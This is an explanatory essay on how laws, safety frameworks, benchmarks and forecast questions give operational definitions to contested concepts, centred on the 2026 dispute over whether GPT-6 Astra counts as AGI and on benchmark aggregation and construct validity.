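# How AI laws, safety frameworks, benchmarks and forecast questions define disputed concepts

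## What it takes to make a disputed concept checkable

Words such as "autonomy", "personhood" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly an AI with the breadth of human ability) have no agreed meaning. Legislatures, AI companies, benchmark builders and forecasting sites still have to apply them to particular cases and reach verdicts that other people can check. To do this, they use operational definitions, which specify what to observe or do to decide whether a concept applies. For example, a clerk can decide whether someone is an adult by checking their birth certificate to see whether they are at least eighteen.

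In September 2026, there was no agreed way to tell from a model's benchmark scores whether it was AGI. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI and welcomed them to "the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He named no test and left it "up to the reader to decide" whether Astra qualified (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. News reports also worded OpenAI's definition of AGI differently. Constantin gave it as systems generally smarter than humans, while Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the wording of the company's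 charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

That same week OpenAI applied another debatable word to the same model, rating Astra "critical" for cybersecurity under its preparedness framework, the company's written policy on dangerous capabilities. Fried explains the rating as the potential to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had already slowed the release to add safety testing, and it limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. The term "AGI" had no comparable consequences. According to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), Brockman told reporters that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

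### Why some words resist definition

The simplest obstacle is vagueness, the lack of a sharp boundary. Nobody can say exactly how many grains of sand make a heap, and examining the sand more closely does not help. The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" is vague in the same way, since "most" might mean 51% or 90%. Vagueness is easy to fix by choosing a cutoff, such as the eighteenth birthday for legal adulthood. People do not mature overnight, so this cutoff treats people born a day apart differently for no deep reason, but most societies accept that in order to have a definite answer.

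The remedy works because everyone agrees that adulthood comes with age and disagrees only about the age at which it starts. For some words, people disagree about what to measure. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie named such concepts and defined them as those whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". His examples include art, social justice and democracy. One person takes democracy to mean above all that a majority can remove its government, another that every citizen has an equal chance of office, and a third that citizens take a continuous part in political life. A society might do well on the last two without competitive elections. The three people could agree on every fact about that society and still disagree about whether to call it democratic.

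Gallie listed conditions for such a concept. The word must praise an achievement. The achievement must have several parts, which people can rank in different orders of importance, and it must be open to change in ways nobody can predict. Each side must also know that others use the word differently, and must use its own meaning against theirs. Gallie added two conditions to distinguish a real contest from a case where people are using one word for several different things. All sides must trace their use back to an original example whose authority they accept, and it must be at least plausible that their rivalry keeps the original achievement alive or improves it.

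Gallie imagined a championship in a game something like skittles. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they think it plays best. He made this example by removing the points system, the fixed season and the official judges from an ordinary league. With these restored, supporters would still argue about who plays best, but the league would have a champion at the end of every season. An operational definition of a contested word similarly gives people an answer they can act on, but to a narrower question than the one they were arguing about.

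How well AGI fits this account is debatable. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call AGI a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, so defining it partly means saying which abilities are worth having. The charter definition, for instance, ranks economically valuable work above other kinds. People who know the same systems disagree on this. In Musser, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they were general even when they were barely articulate. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, replies in effect that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Agüera y Arcas gives most weight to breadth and Bach to efficient learning, much as Gallie's teams favour speed or direction.

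Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested one claim against five families of definition. The claim was that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on a ladder of capabilities, a psychometric profile or the efficiency of learning new skills, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so another scorer or a newer model might well change individual results. The overall split is harder to dismiss because the families measure different things. Aguilera Briones claims only a partial fit with Gallie's account and leaves open whether the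 rival camps share an original example, but he predicts from that fit that more evidence about capabilities will not, by itself, end the argument.

Some writers would not want disagreement over a concept to end. In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work on privacy by Mulligan and colleagues, who argued that disagreement about the word is useful because it lets the concept adapt to new technology. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also warn of an "illusion of consensus", in which a shared term hides that people are pursuing different goals. A neat operational definition can add to that illusion if its users forget how many choices went into it.

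A word can also be clear until something unexpected turns up. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this possibility open texture in his 1945 essay "Verifiability". If a creature passed every test for being a cat and then grew to a gigantic size, people who had never had difficulty with the word "cat" would not know whether it applied. More precise rules can reduce vagueness, which concerns borderline cases that people already know about, but they cannot eliminate open texture, because no list of rules covers every possible surprise.

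The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that forbids vehicles in the park plainly excludes a family car, but it is unclear whether it excludes an electric toy car. Hart thought the people who made the rule had not only failed to predict toy cars but had also never weighed children's play against quiet in the park, so they had no settled aim that a judge could look up. Somebody has to make that choice when a toy car arrives.

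### Why a measurement is not the whole meaning

One way to make a disputed concept checkable is to define it by how it is measured. The physicist Percy Bridgman took this position in 1927, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Operationalism* (2009) traces it partly to a practical problem in his laboratory at Harvard. Bridgman produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to keep establishing new measures to know what pressure he had reached.

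Bridgman's main example was length. A ruler works for a table, but for the distance to the moon physicists time a light signal there and back, and for distant stars they need long chains of inference. Bridgman concluded that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On a strict reading, two ways of measuring length therefore give two concepts. He allowed them to share a name if they give the same numbers, within experimental error, over the range where both work.

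Psychologists took this up eagerly. Edward Tolman, who studied rats, treated hunger as time since the last feeding, which an assistant can check with a clock. Edwin Boring had written a few years before Bridgman's book that "intelligence is what the tests test". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite this line when they discuss the circularity of intelligence testing.

The standard objection is that a concept is more than any one way of measuring it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Gillies argued that if a method of measurement completely defines a concept, the method is automatically valid and there is no point in asking whether it is a good one. But it is sensible to ask. A sick rat may have gone a day without food and not want any, and an experimenter who notices this is using an idea of hunger that differs from hours without food. *Operationism again* points out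 that a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly may both read 37. Without a concept that connects the two readings, the match means nothing. Carl Hempel objected that having a separate concept for every instrument would break up the unified account of nature that scientists are after.

Later psychologists kept using operational definitions but dropped the theory of meaning behind them. On Uljana Feest's reading, which the encyclopedia reports, they treated these definitions as provisional and partial statements of which observations would count as signs of what they were studying. Researchers could therefore still question a test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the concept it is said to measure, and could replace the test. OpenAI described both FrontierMath's top tier and ARC-AGI-3 as saturated by Astra, with scores so near the maximum that the tests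 can barely register further improvement. Bridgman's gauges had a similar problem. He required a new gauge to agree with the old one wherever both could give a reading, which is still a good condition for replacing a test.

### The six parts of an operational definition

Aguilera Briones points out that the everyday phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Drafting a checkable definition consists mostly of writing down such choices.

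Suppose two friends bet that by the end of 2027 an AI system will be "as good as a doctor at diagnosis". As it stands they could argue about the result forever. To settle the bet they need six things in writing:

- An indicator, the observable thing that stands in for the concept. They might choose the share of correct diagnoses on a named collection of 200 past cases.
- A threshold, the value or described condition at which the verdict changes. Here it could be the median score of twenty practising physicians.
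- Test conditions. Can the physicians look things up? Can the system order further tests, and has it already seen the cases in training? Different answers could easily reverse the result.
- A decider, the person, body or program that applies the text. If one of the friends is the decider, the other should ask for better odds.
- A rule for unforeseen cases. The owner of the collection may withdraw it, or the best system may go to a single hospital that publishes nothing. The friends can agree to cancel the bet, to use a substitute, or to leave it to the decider.
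- A procedure for revision, which says who may change the text, when, and whether a change affects a bet already running.

Picking a threshold deals with vagueness, and the rule for unforeseen cases partly deals with open texture. Contestedness is harder to deal with, because choosing an indicator means taking a side in the dispute. Someone who values bedside manner could fairly object that 200 written cases leave out half of what a doctor does. That objection would stand even if all six parts were in order, because a definition can be easy to check and still have poor construct validity.

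Brockman's AGI claim had very little on this list except a decider, which was every reader. The "critical" rating had a threshold stated in words, and OpenAI decided whether it was met.

Drafters also choose how much to decide in advance. A rule, such as a speed limit, specifies what is required, while a standard, such as "drive reasonably", leaves that to whoever judges the case.

### Four institutions that need a verdict

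How much care the six parts deserve depends on what happens after the verdict. Most attempts to define disputed words about AI appear in one of four kinds of text. A statute is a law passed by a legislature. A safety framework is a developer's own policy on which model abilities trigger which safeguards. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method. A forecast question is a question about a future event, with resolution criteria that set out how it will be settled.

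| Institution | What follows from a verdict | Who bears the cost of a wrong one | How easily the text can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legal duties, rights, penalties, or powers for a regulator | Firms with duties that serve no purpose; the public, if a dangerous system falls outside the law | Slowly, through the legislature, unless it has let an agency make updates |
| Safety framework | Extra safeguards, restricted access or a delayed release | The developer, if the rating is too high; users and outsiders, if it is too low | Easily, since the developer can rewrite its own policy |
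| Benchmark | A score and a place in a ranking | Anyone who relies on the score to buy, regulate or plan research | Easily, though scores on a new version may not be comparable with old ones |
| Forecast question | Forecasters gain or lose points or money | Forecasters who read the text correctly; readers who relied on the probability | With difficulty once forecasting has begun, because people have already committed to the wording |

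In the safety framework row, a developer that rates its own model too high loses sales, while much of the harm from rating it too low falls on other people. This gives companies an incentive to rate low. They do not always act on it, as the delay to Astra shows, but it is a good reason to look closely at who decides.

A statute can bind an unwilling developer, but when it does so also depends on how it is drafted. Constantin notes that the European Commission can use its powers to evaluate a model only once the model is on the market, and that the American government's pre-release review is voluntary. A statutory verdict on a model like Astra may therefore come after customers already have it.

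A benchmark score does not by itself require anyone to act, but people use scores to make other decisions. Someone writing a forecast question may use a score as the indicator that settles it, and a company may use one to decide whether a model needs more safeguards. If the benchmark measures the wrong thing, a forecaster can lose money or a company can release a model too early because of a choice that a test designer made for some other purpose.

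## Lists of tests: how AGI is turned into a score

The two friends who bet on diagnosis could settle their bet with one kind of test, but testing for AGI takes many kinds because generality means doing well at very different things. A definition of AGI therefore needs a set of tasks and an aggregation rule, which combines the results into one verdict. Published definitions differ on both.

### What each definition tests

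OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance on "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't list occupations or specify whether "most" refers to workers, hours or wages. A system that outperformed people in jobs that employ 30% of workers but pay 55% of wages would meet the definition if work were measured by wages, but not if it were measured by number of workers. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, points out in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If a country began to pay much more for care work, for example, a system could stop qualifying as AGI even though its software hadn't changed.

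Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind viewed the charter more favorably in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They liked that it ignores how a system works inside and offers a possible measure. But they doubted that economic value captures every part of intelligence, such as artistic creativity. They also noted that a system creates economic value only once people use it, so legal or social obstacles could keep a capable system from qualifying. They wanted a definition to depend on what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

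Morris and colleagues proposed grading AI systems on performance and generality. The lowest performance level, "Emerging", means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" start at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's programming is compared with that of programmers. "Superhuman" means better than everyone. For generality, a system is classed as either narrow or general. A Competent AGI, which the group thought closest to what most people had meant by AGI, must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks. It must also be able to learn new skills, but it doesn't have to perform physical tasks. The group did not supply the list of tasks. In 2023 it rated ChatGPT an Emerging AGI, though it called its ratings of existing systems approximate.

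In March 2026 another Google DeepMind team, with several of the same members, filled in some of the gaps. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. The team wants private test questions, an outside audit, and human volunteers who take the same tests under the same conditions. A system gets a percentile for each faculty but no total score. The team considers a system that scores above the human median in all ten "likely to perform well in many real-world contexts".

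This pattern is in one respect easier to reach than Competent AGI, because the volunteers are a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A mediocre programmer would beat most of them at programming but lose to most programmers. It is harder in another respect, because the system must be above the median in every faculty, whereas the 2023 rule had to be met only on most tasks. Shane Legg, who helped to popularise the term AGI, is an author of both papers.

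The most detailed list is in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The list is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. It has ten domains, each worth 10% of the score and divided into smaller items. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, covers induction (4%), deduction (2%), working out what other people know or believe (2%), planning (1%) and adapting to unstated rules (1%). Many items are easy for people, such as saying what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. There is no fixed set of questions, so anyone can assess a system by hand with the best tests available at the time.

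| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026, the project's website still listed only these two totals, and Hendrycks and colleagues had published no score for any model released that year. They say a score concerns human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. A system could therefore meet their definition of AGI but not the charter's, or the reverse.

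Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a bet at the end of 2024 about how many of ten tasks AI would complete by the end of 2027. They regarded success on eight as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing a legal brief without inventing cases, and converting any proof in the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. Three others are writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. A system that completed the other seven tasks would still need one of these three to reach eight, and almost no human ever achieves any of them.

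An earlier list, by Marcus, had five tasks. Morris and colleagues thought that failing some of them might show that a system was not AGI, but doubted that passing them was enough to show that it was. Short lists generally have this problem, because a developer can work on the listed tasks and neglect everything else.

### How the results add up

Three hypothetical systems are each scored from 0 to 100 in ten domains. The first scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. The second scores 100 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth. The third scores 60 in all ten.

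| Aggregation rule | Nine at 100, one at 0 | Nine at 100, one at 10 | All ten at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90 | 91 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 79 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 53 | 60 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| At least 50 in most domains | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| At least 50 in every domain | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 100 in at least eight domains | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 100 in every domain | Fail | Fail | Fail |

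The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten, so strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The harmonic mean penalizes low scores even more. The first system scores far higher than the third on the arithmetic mean but far lower on the geometric mean.

The last four rows resemble the rules in the published definitions. Morris and colleagues use the word "most", so a system can fail completely at a minority of tasks and still qualify. The pattern that Burnell and colleagues single out allows no weak faculty. Marcus and Brundage allow any two failures, however bad.

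Hendrycks and colleagues report progress as an arithmetic mean, but they reserve the name AGI for a score of 100%, which requires full marks in all ten domains. Replacing the mean with another average would change how far away AGI seems but not which systems count as AGI, because any sensible average of ten perfect scores is 100%. A reader who sees GPT-5's score of 57% will naturally think the model is more than halfway to AGI, but that impression depends on letting full marks in mathematics offset a zero in memory storage.

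People who do well in one ability tend to do well in others, so a person's average score seldom hides a complete failure. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics but could not retain what a user had told it the day before, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person. The average score on a set of tests designed for people can therefore be misleading for a machine, even if it works well for people.

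### Replacing the arithmetic mean

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total for this reason. His argument is that abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, so the weakest can limit what the whole system achieves. Instead of choosing one mean, he uses a family of them. For scores s₁ to sₙ and a setting p, the generalised mean is

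M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

M(p) is the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls towards minus infinity. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) as p runs from −1 to 1. It lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58%, the total he used, to 24%.

If any score is zero, the geometric and harmonic means are also zero, whatever the other scores are. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with one millionth of full marks. In his table, GPT-5 has a geometric mean of 16%, but it would be 0% with a true zero and about 39% with a floor of 1% of full marks. The 24% also depends partly on the choice of floor. It is hard to justify one millionth rather than 1%, which is ten thousand times larger, as the value for "minimal detectable competence".

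He also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support because percentages on two differently built tests have no common scale, and harder puzzles would have given the same model lower scores.

The better argument for his approach is that it gives more credit for improving a severe weakness. Suppose GPT-5's memory storage score alone rose from 0 to 30 out of 100. On the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published, the arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 60, about the same gain as from a modest improvement in speed and vision. The geometric mean, with no floor, would rise from 0 to about 54. The large jump is right if a lack of memory stops a system from doing most long jobs, but the 3-point gain may be more accurate if the system can get by with a file of notes.

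The choice of mean therefore depends on how far one ability can substitute for another, which may differ by domain. The sources also disagree on whether notes should count. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying ability and distrust tasks that a system might solve with "compensatory strategies". Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, arguing that developers often do not disclose the parts and that nobody uses the bare model. They admit the awkward result that a model becomes more intelligent when someone builds better software around it.

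The choice of weights can change which system scores higher, even when everyone uses the arithmetic mean. *EvalResearchBench* (2026), a benchmark for whether AI agents can build their own feedback for self-improvement, has fourteen tests in three domains. Grok leads Astra by 22.18 to 21.35 when every test has equal weight, but Astra leads by 25.20 to 21.14 when every domain does. The domains contain different numbers of tests, so weighting tests equally gives more weight to the domains with more tests. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted their domains equally to reward breadth, which makes speed count as much as reasoning.

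Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, recommends keeping the detail that a later decision will need, because different sets of results can produce the same average. For example, a law firm needs to know how often a research tool invents cases, and a total score for "legal reasoning" might not show that. This is a reason to use a profile like the one Burnell and colleagues propose. But a profile can't be used to settle a bet or trigger a contract term until somebody adds a rule about which profiles qualify.

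### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

After OpenAI released Astra, Greg Brockman told an interviewer, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, found that neither man had specified a definition, test or standard of evidence, so it compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades.

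The proposals go back to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. The Society cites evidence from earlier GPT models for this test. Morris and colleagues had already written in 2023 that language models passed some versions of it, and took this as a sign that the test was too easy. Other tests on the Society's list require a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen or take university courses as a robot student. A software model's failure to make coffee matters only if the definition of AGI includes physical tasks, and most recent definitions exclude them.

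The Society also collected Astra's benchmark results, including 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use), 59.3% on the professional tasks of Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench (office processes). On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model. With the lower ARC-AGI-3 score, these seven results have an arithmetic mean of 64% and a geometric mean of 62%. The choice of mean makes little difference here because no score is near zero.

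But the seven benchmarks were not chosen to cover the ten domains, and none tests long-term memory storage separately, the domain in which GPT-5 scored zero. The consultancy Forrester writes in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that what Astra learns during a run "dies with the run". If Astra had full marks in the other nine domains and still stored nothing, it would score 90% by arithmetic mean and 0% by geometric mean, like the first imaginary system. Nobody has published the scores needed to tell how close Astra is to that result.

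Putting the Society's evidence together with the definitions gives the following results.

| Definition | What a system must do | Astra in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Pass for a human in conversation | Yes in some versions, on evidence from earlier GPT models |
| Levels of AGI, Emerging | Match or slightly beat an unskilled person over a wide range of tasks | Yes; ChatGPT already had this rating in 2023 |
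| Levels of AGI, Competent | Reach the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Untested, for lack of a standard set of tasks |
| Burnell and colleagues | Beat the median adult in all ten faculties | Untested |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Score 100% | No published score |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Undetermined |
| Marcus-Brundage list | Complete eight of ten tasks | Not shown |
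| Forrester, stage one | Build tools, learn and collaborate under close supervision | Yes, by Forrester's own scoring |

The charter's entry is the most surprising, since the definition is OpenAI's own. The company has a benchmark of professional tasks, GDPval, that is directly relevant to economically valuable work, but it reported no GDPval result for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). The 41.4% on AutomationBench does not look like superiority at most office work, but the result is inconclusive without a human score on the same tasks.

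For the Marcus-Brundage list, the entry rests on Marcus's own remarks about Astra, reproduced in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. He wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks, and that he would like to see Astra try. Within days, OpenAI provided some evidence on the task of converting proofs when it disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, a stronger, unreleased model produced the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. This is a single proof, though a very hard one, and the task requires converting arbitrary proofs. The AGI Society also cautions that Astra alone may not be able to do what several of OpenAI's systems do together.

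### The argument over whether AGI has arrived

Brockman's claim is easier to defend as a remark about history than as a measurement. He said that people might look back in a few years and decide that AGI dated from about this time. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, compares the claim with dating the smartphone era from the first smartphone, which lacked most of what phones do now. If the claim is read this way, the lack of a test matters less, but nobody can check the claim yet. Bauschard's own verdict was "proto-AGI".

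Huang's statement is harder to defend. It was his second such declaration in 2026, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, and for the first he had cited the popularity of AI agents. He also has a direct interest in the answer. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, with 400,000 more on the way. Huang could still be right, but the claim needs evidence beyond his word, and he gave none.

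Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt at a corporate takeover of a scientific question. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with 32 others, yet in this dispute he appealed to the harder list of ten tasks from his bet. The accusation is partly unfair, because the bet came almost a year before the definition. But Forrester is right that several of the ten tasks are beyond nearly every human, which makes the list an odd test of human-level ability.

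Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, uses counterexamples instead of a list. He told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He holds that AGI requires every human ability, so a single failure refutes it. This is the strictest aggregation rule, and it makes AGI very hard to prove because someone can always propose another test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, has a similarly wide definition of AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation called the results a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI, because the benchmark's puzzles have fixed rules and goals that are far simpler than the real world.

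Two other arguments that AGI has not arrived are weaker. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) argues that the dispute would have ended if a system had crossed the line, so none has. But people who disagree about what to measure can keep disagreeing however capable the system becomes, as Aguilera Briones predicted. The second argument is based on financial markets. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports economists' view that real interest rates would rise if explosive growth were coming. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, which pushes rates up. Rates are a fair test of whether investors expect explosive growth, but a system could match an educated adult in every domain and still not produce it, because of its cost, the law or slow adoption.

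Defenders of a graded definition prefer to ask how far a system has progressed towards AGI. Morris and colleagues argue that levels let rival definitions coexist. In their scheme, the view that early chatbots were already AGI fits the Emerging level, and the definition in OpenAI's charter fits Exceptional. There may also be no single moment when AGI arrives. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, cited in 吴 (2026), *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, expects AGI to blend into existing growth so smoothly that nobody will be able to find the turning point afterwards.

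Forrester's verdict shows both the appeal of grading and its main weakness. The firm published its criteria in August 2025, more than a year before it applied them, which protects it from the charge of fitting the definition to the product. It required self-learning, collaboration and tool-building, and divided AGI into four stages, of which the first is "competent". It then described Astra as just over the threshold on two of the three criteria and called collaboration "the thin leg", but still announced that AGI was here. Forrester did not explain in its published verdict how it combines the criteria to decide whether two narrow passes and a doubtful third are enough. Its lowest stage also has "AGI" in its name, as does DeepMind's "Emerging AGI". This lets people announce AGI early, and the argument then moves to which stage deserves the name.

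The remaining position is that the field should stop using "AGI" as a goal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it an "irrelevant marketing term" not long before his colleague announced the AGI era. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a more developed case. They think money and incentives can win acceptance for definitions like the charter's without good scientific or social reasons. They also warn of "generality debt", in which developers use a system's supposed generality to put off deciding what it is for, and they recommend replacing the single goal with several specific ones. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the computer scientist Ben Recht doubted that it matters whether models are generally intelligent, since users need to know whether a tool does a particular job at an acceptable price.

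That is good advice for most users. A hospital choosing software to read scans, for example, does not need an AGI score. But it still has to decide whether excellent results on common diseases can make up for missing a rare one, and dropping the term "AGI" does not make that decision easier.

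## Test conditions: does the result mean what its name says?

Combining test scores into a total only makes sense if each test measures the ability it is named after. Checking this takes a lot of work, as SWE-bench Verified shows. AI companies routinely cited this benchmark when they released new models. It consists of 500 software problems reported in twelve open-source Python projects. The model gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and writes a fix without seeing the tests that will grade it. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers vetted the problems, three checking each one.

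A model that scores 80% has passed the tests for 80% of these problems. Its score supports a broader claim about software engineering only if the benchmark has construct validity. Researchers look for four kinds of evidence of this validity.

### Four kinds of evidence

Content evidence concerns whether the tasks cover the whole concept. Epoch AI found that an experienced engineer could complete about 90% of the benchmark's fixes in under an hour. The tasks are also described more clearly than most engineers can expect at work, and the right solution is less open to debate. The benchmark leaves out other parts of software engineering, such as designing new systems and finding out what a customer wants. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can make small, well-described repairs in Python, but weaker evidence that it can do the rest of the job.

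Criterion evidence compares a test score with an outcome outside the test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written fixes. They also reviewed human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of those. METR did not tell them who had written each fix. Even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency with the earlier decisions, they would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the automated tests. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem. METR does not treat this gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do, because they had only one attempt and no feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

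A test has convergent evidence when its results agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant evidence when they agree less with those of tests of different abilities. If SWE-bench Verified ranked models in the same order as a trivia quiz but in a different order from other programming tests, it would be a doubtful measure of programming.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see which benchmarks agreed. They used only tasks that a model answers in a single turn, which excludes SWE-bench Verified. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as with other reasoning tests. Safety tests that shared a label, such as "bias", often agreed poorly. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the scoring format was a better predictor of agreement than the concept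 being tested.

One example is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, so a model can improve its BBQ score by reasoning better, without becoming less biased. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish for a new model.

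Poor agreement does not prove that a test is bad. A newborn's Apgar score adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together, and bias may also have several fairly independent parts. Strong agreement is ambiguous too, because a generally capable model tends to do well at everything. Desai and colleagues did not remove that effect from their comparisons.

### From a word to a score

When a test does badly on one of these checks, either the definition or the test itself could be at fault. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate the two with a four-level sequence from the social sciences:

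1. The background concept is everything that people mean by the word.
2. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, which says what to observe and how the observations combine.
3. The measuring instrument is the set of procedures that carries this out, such as instructions for graders and scoring rules.
4. The measurements are the resulting scores.

The paper's main example is a measure of how often a chatbot demeans social groups. Researchers might choose several groups and count particular patterns of language, such as comparing people to animals. People with disabilities might object that the list leaves out calling them "inspirational". That is a criticism of the systematized concept, and making it requires no programming experience. If a bug drops one of the patterns from the total, a programmer needs to repair the instrument, but the definition can stay as it is.

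Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a test, without first defining the concept precisely. This makes it hard to tell what two tests with the same label have in common. For example, the mathematics benchmark MATH starts from "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath starts from what AI might contribute to mathematical research. A model could do well on one and badly on the other without either test being faulty.

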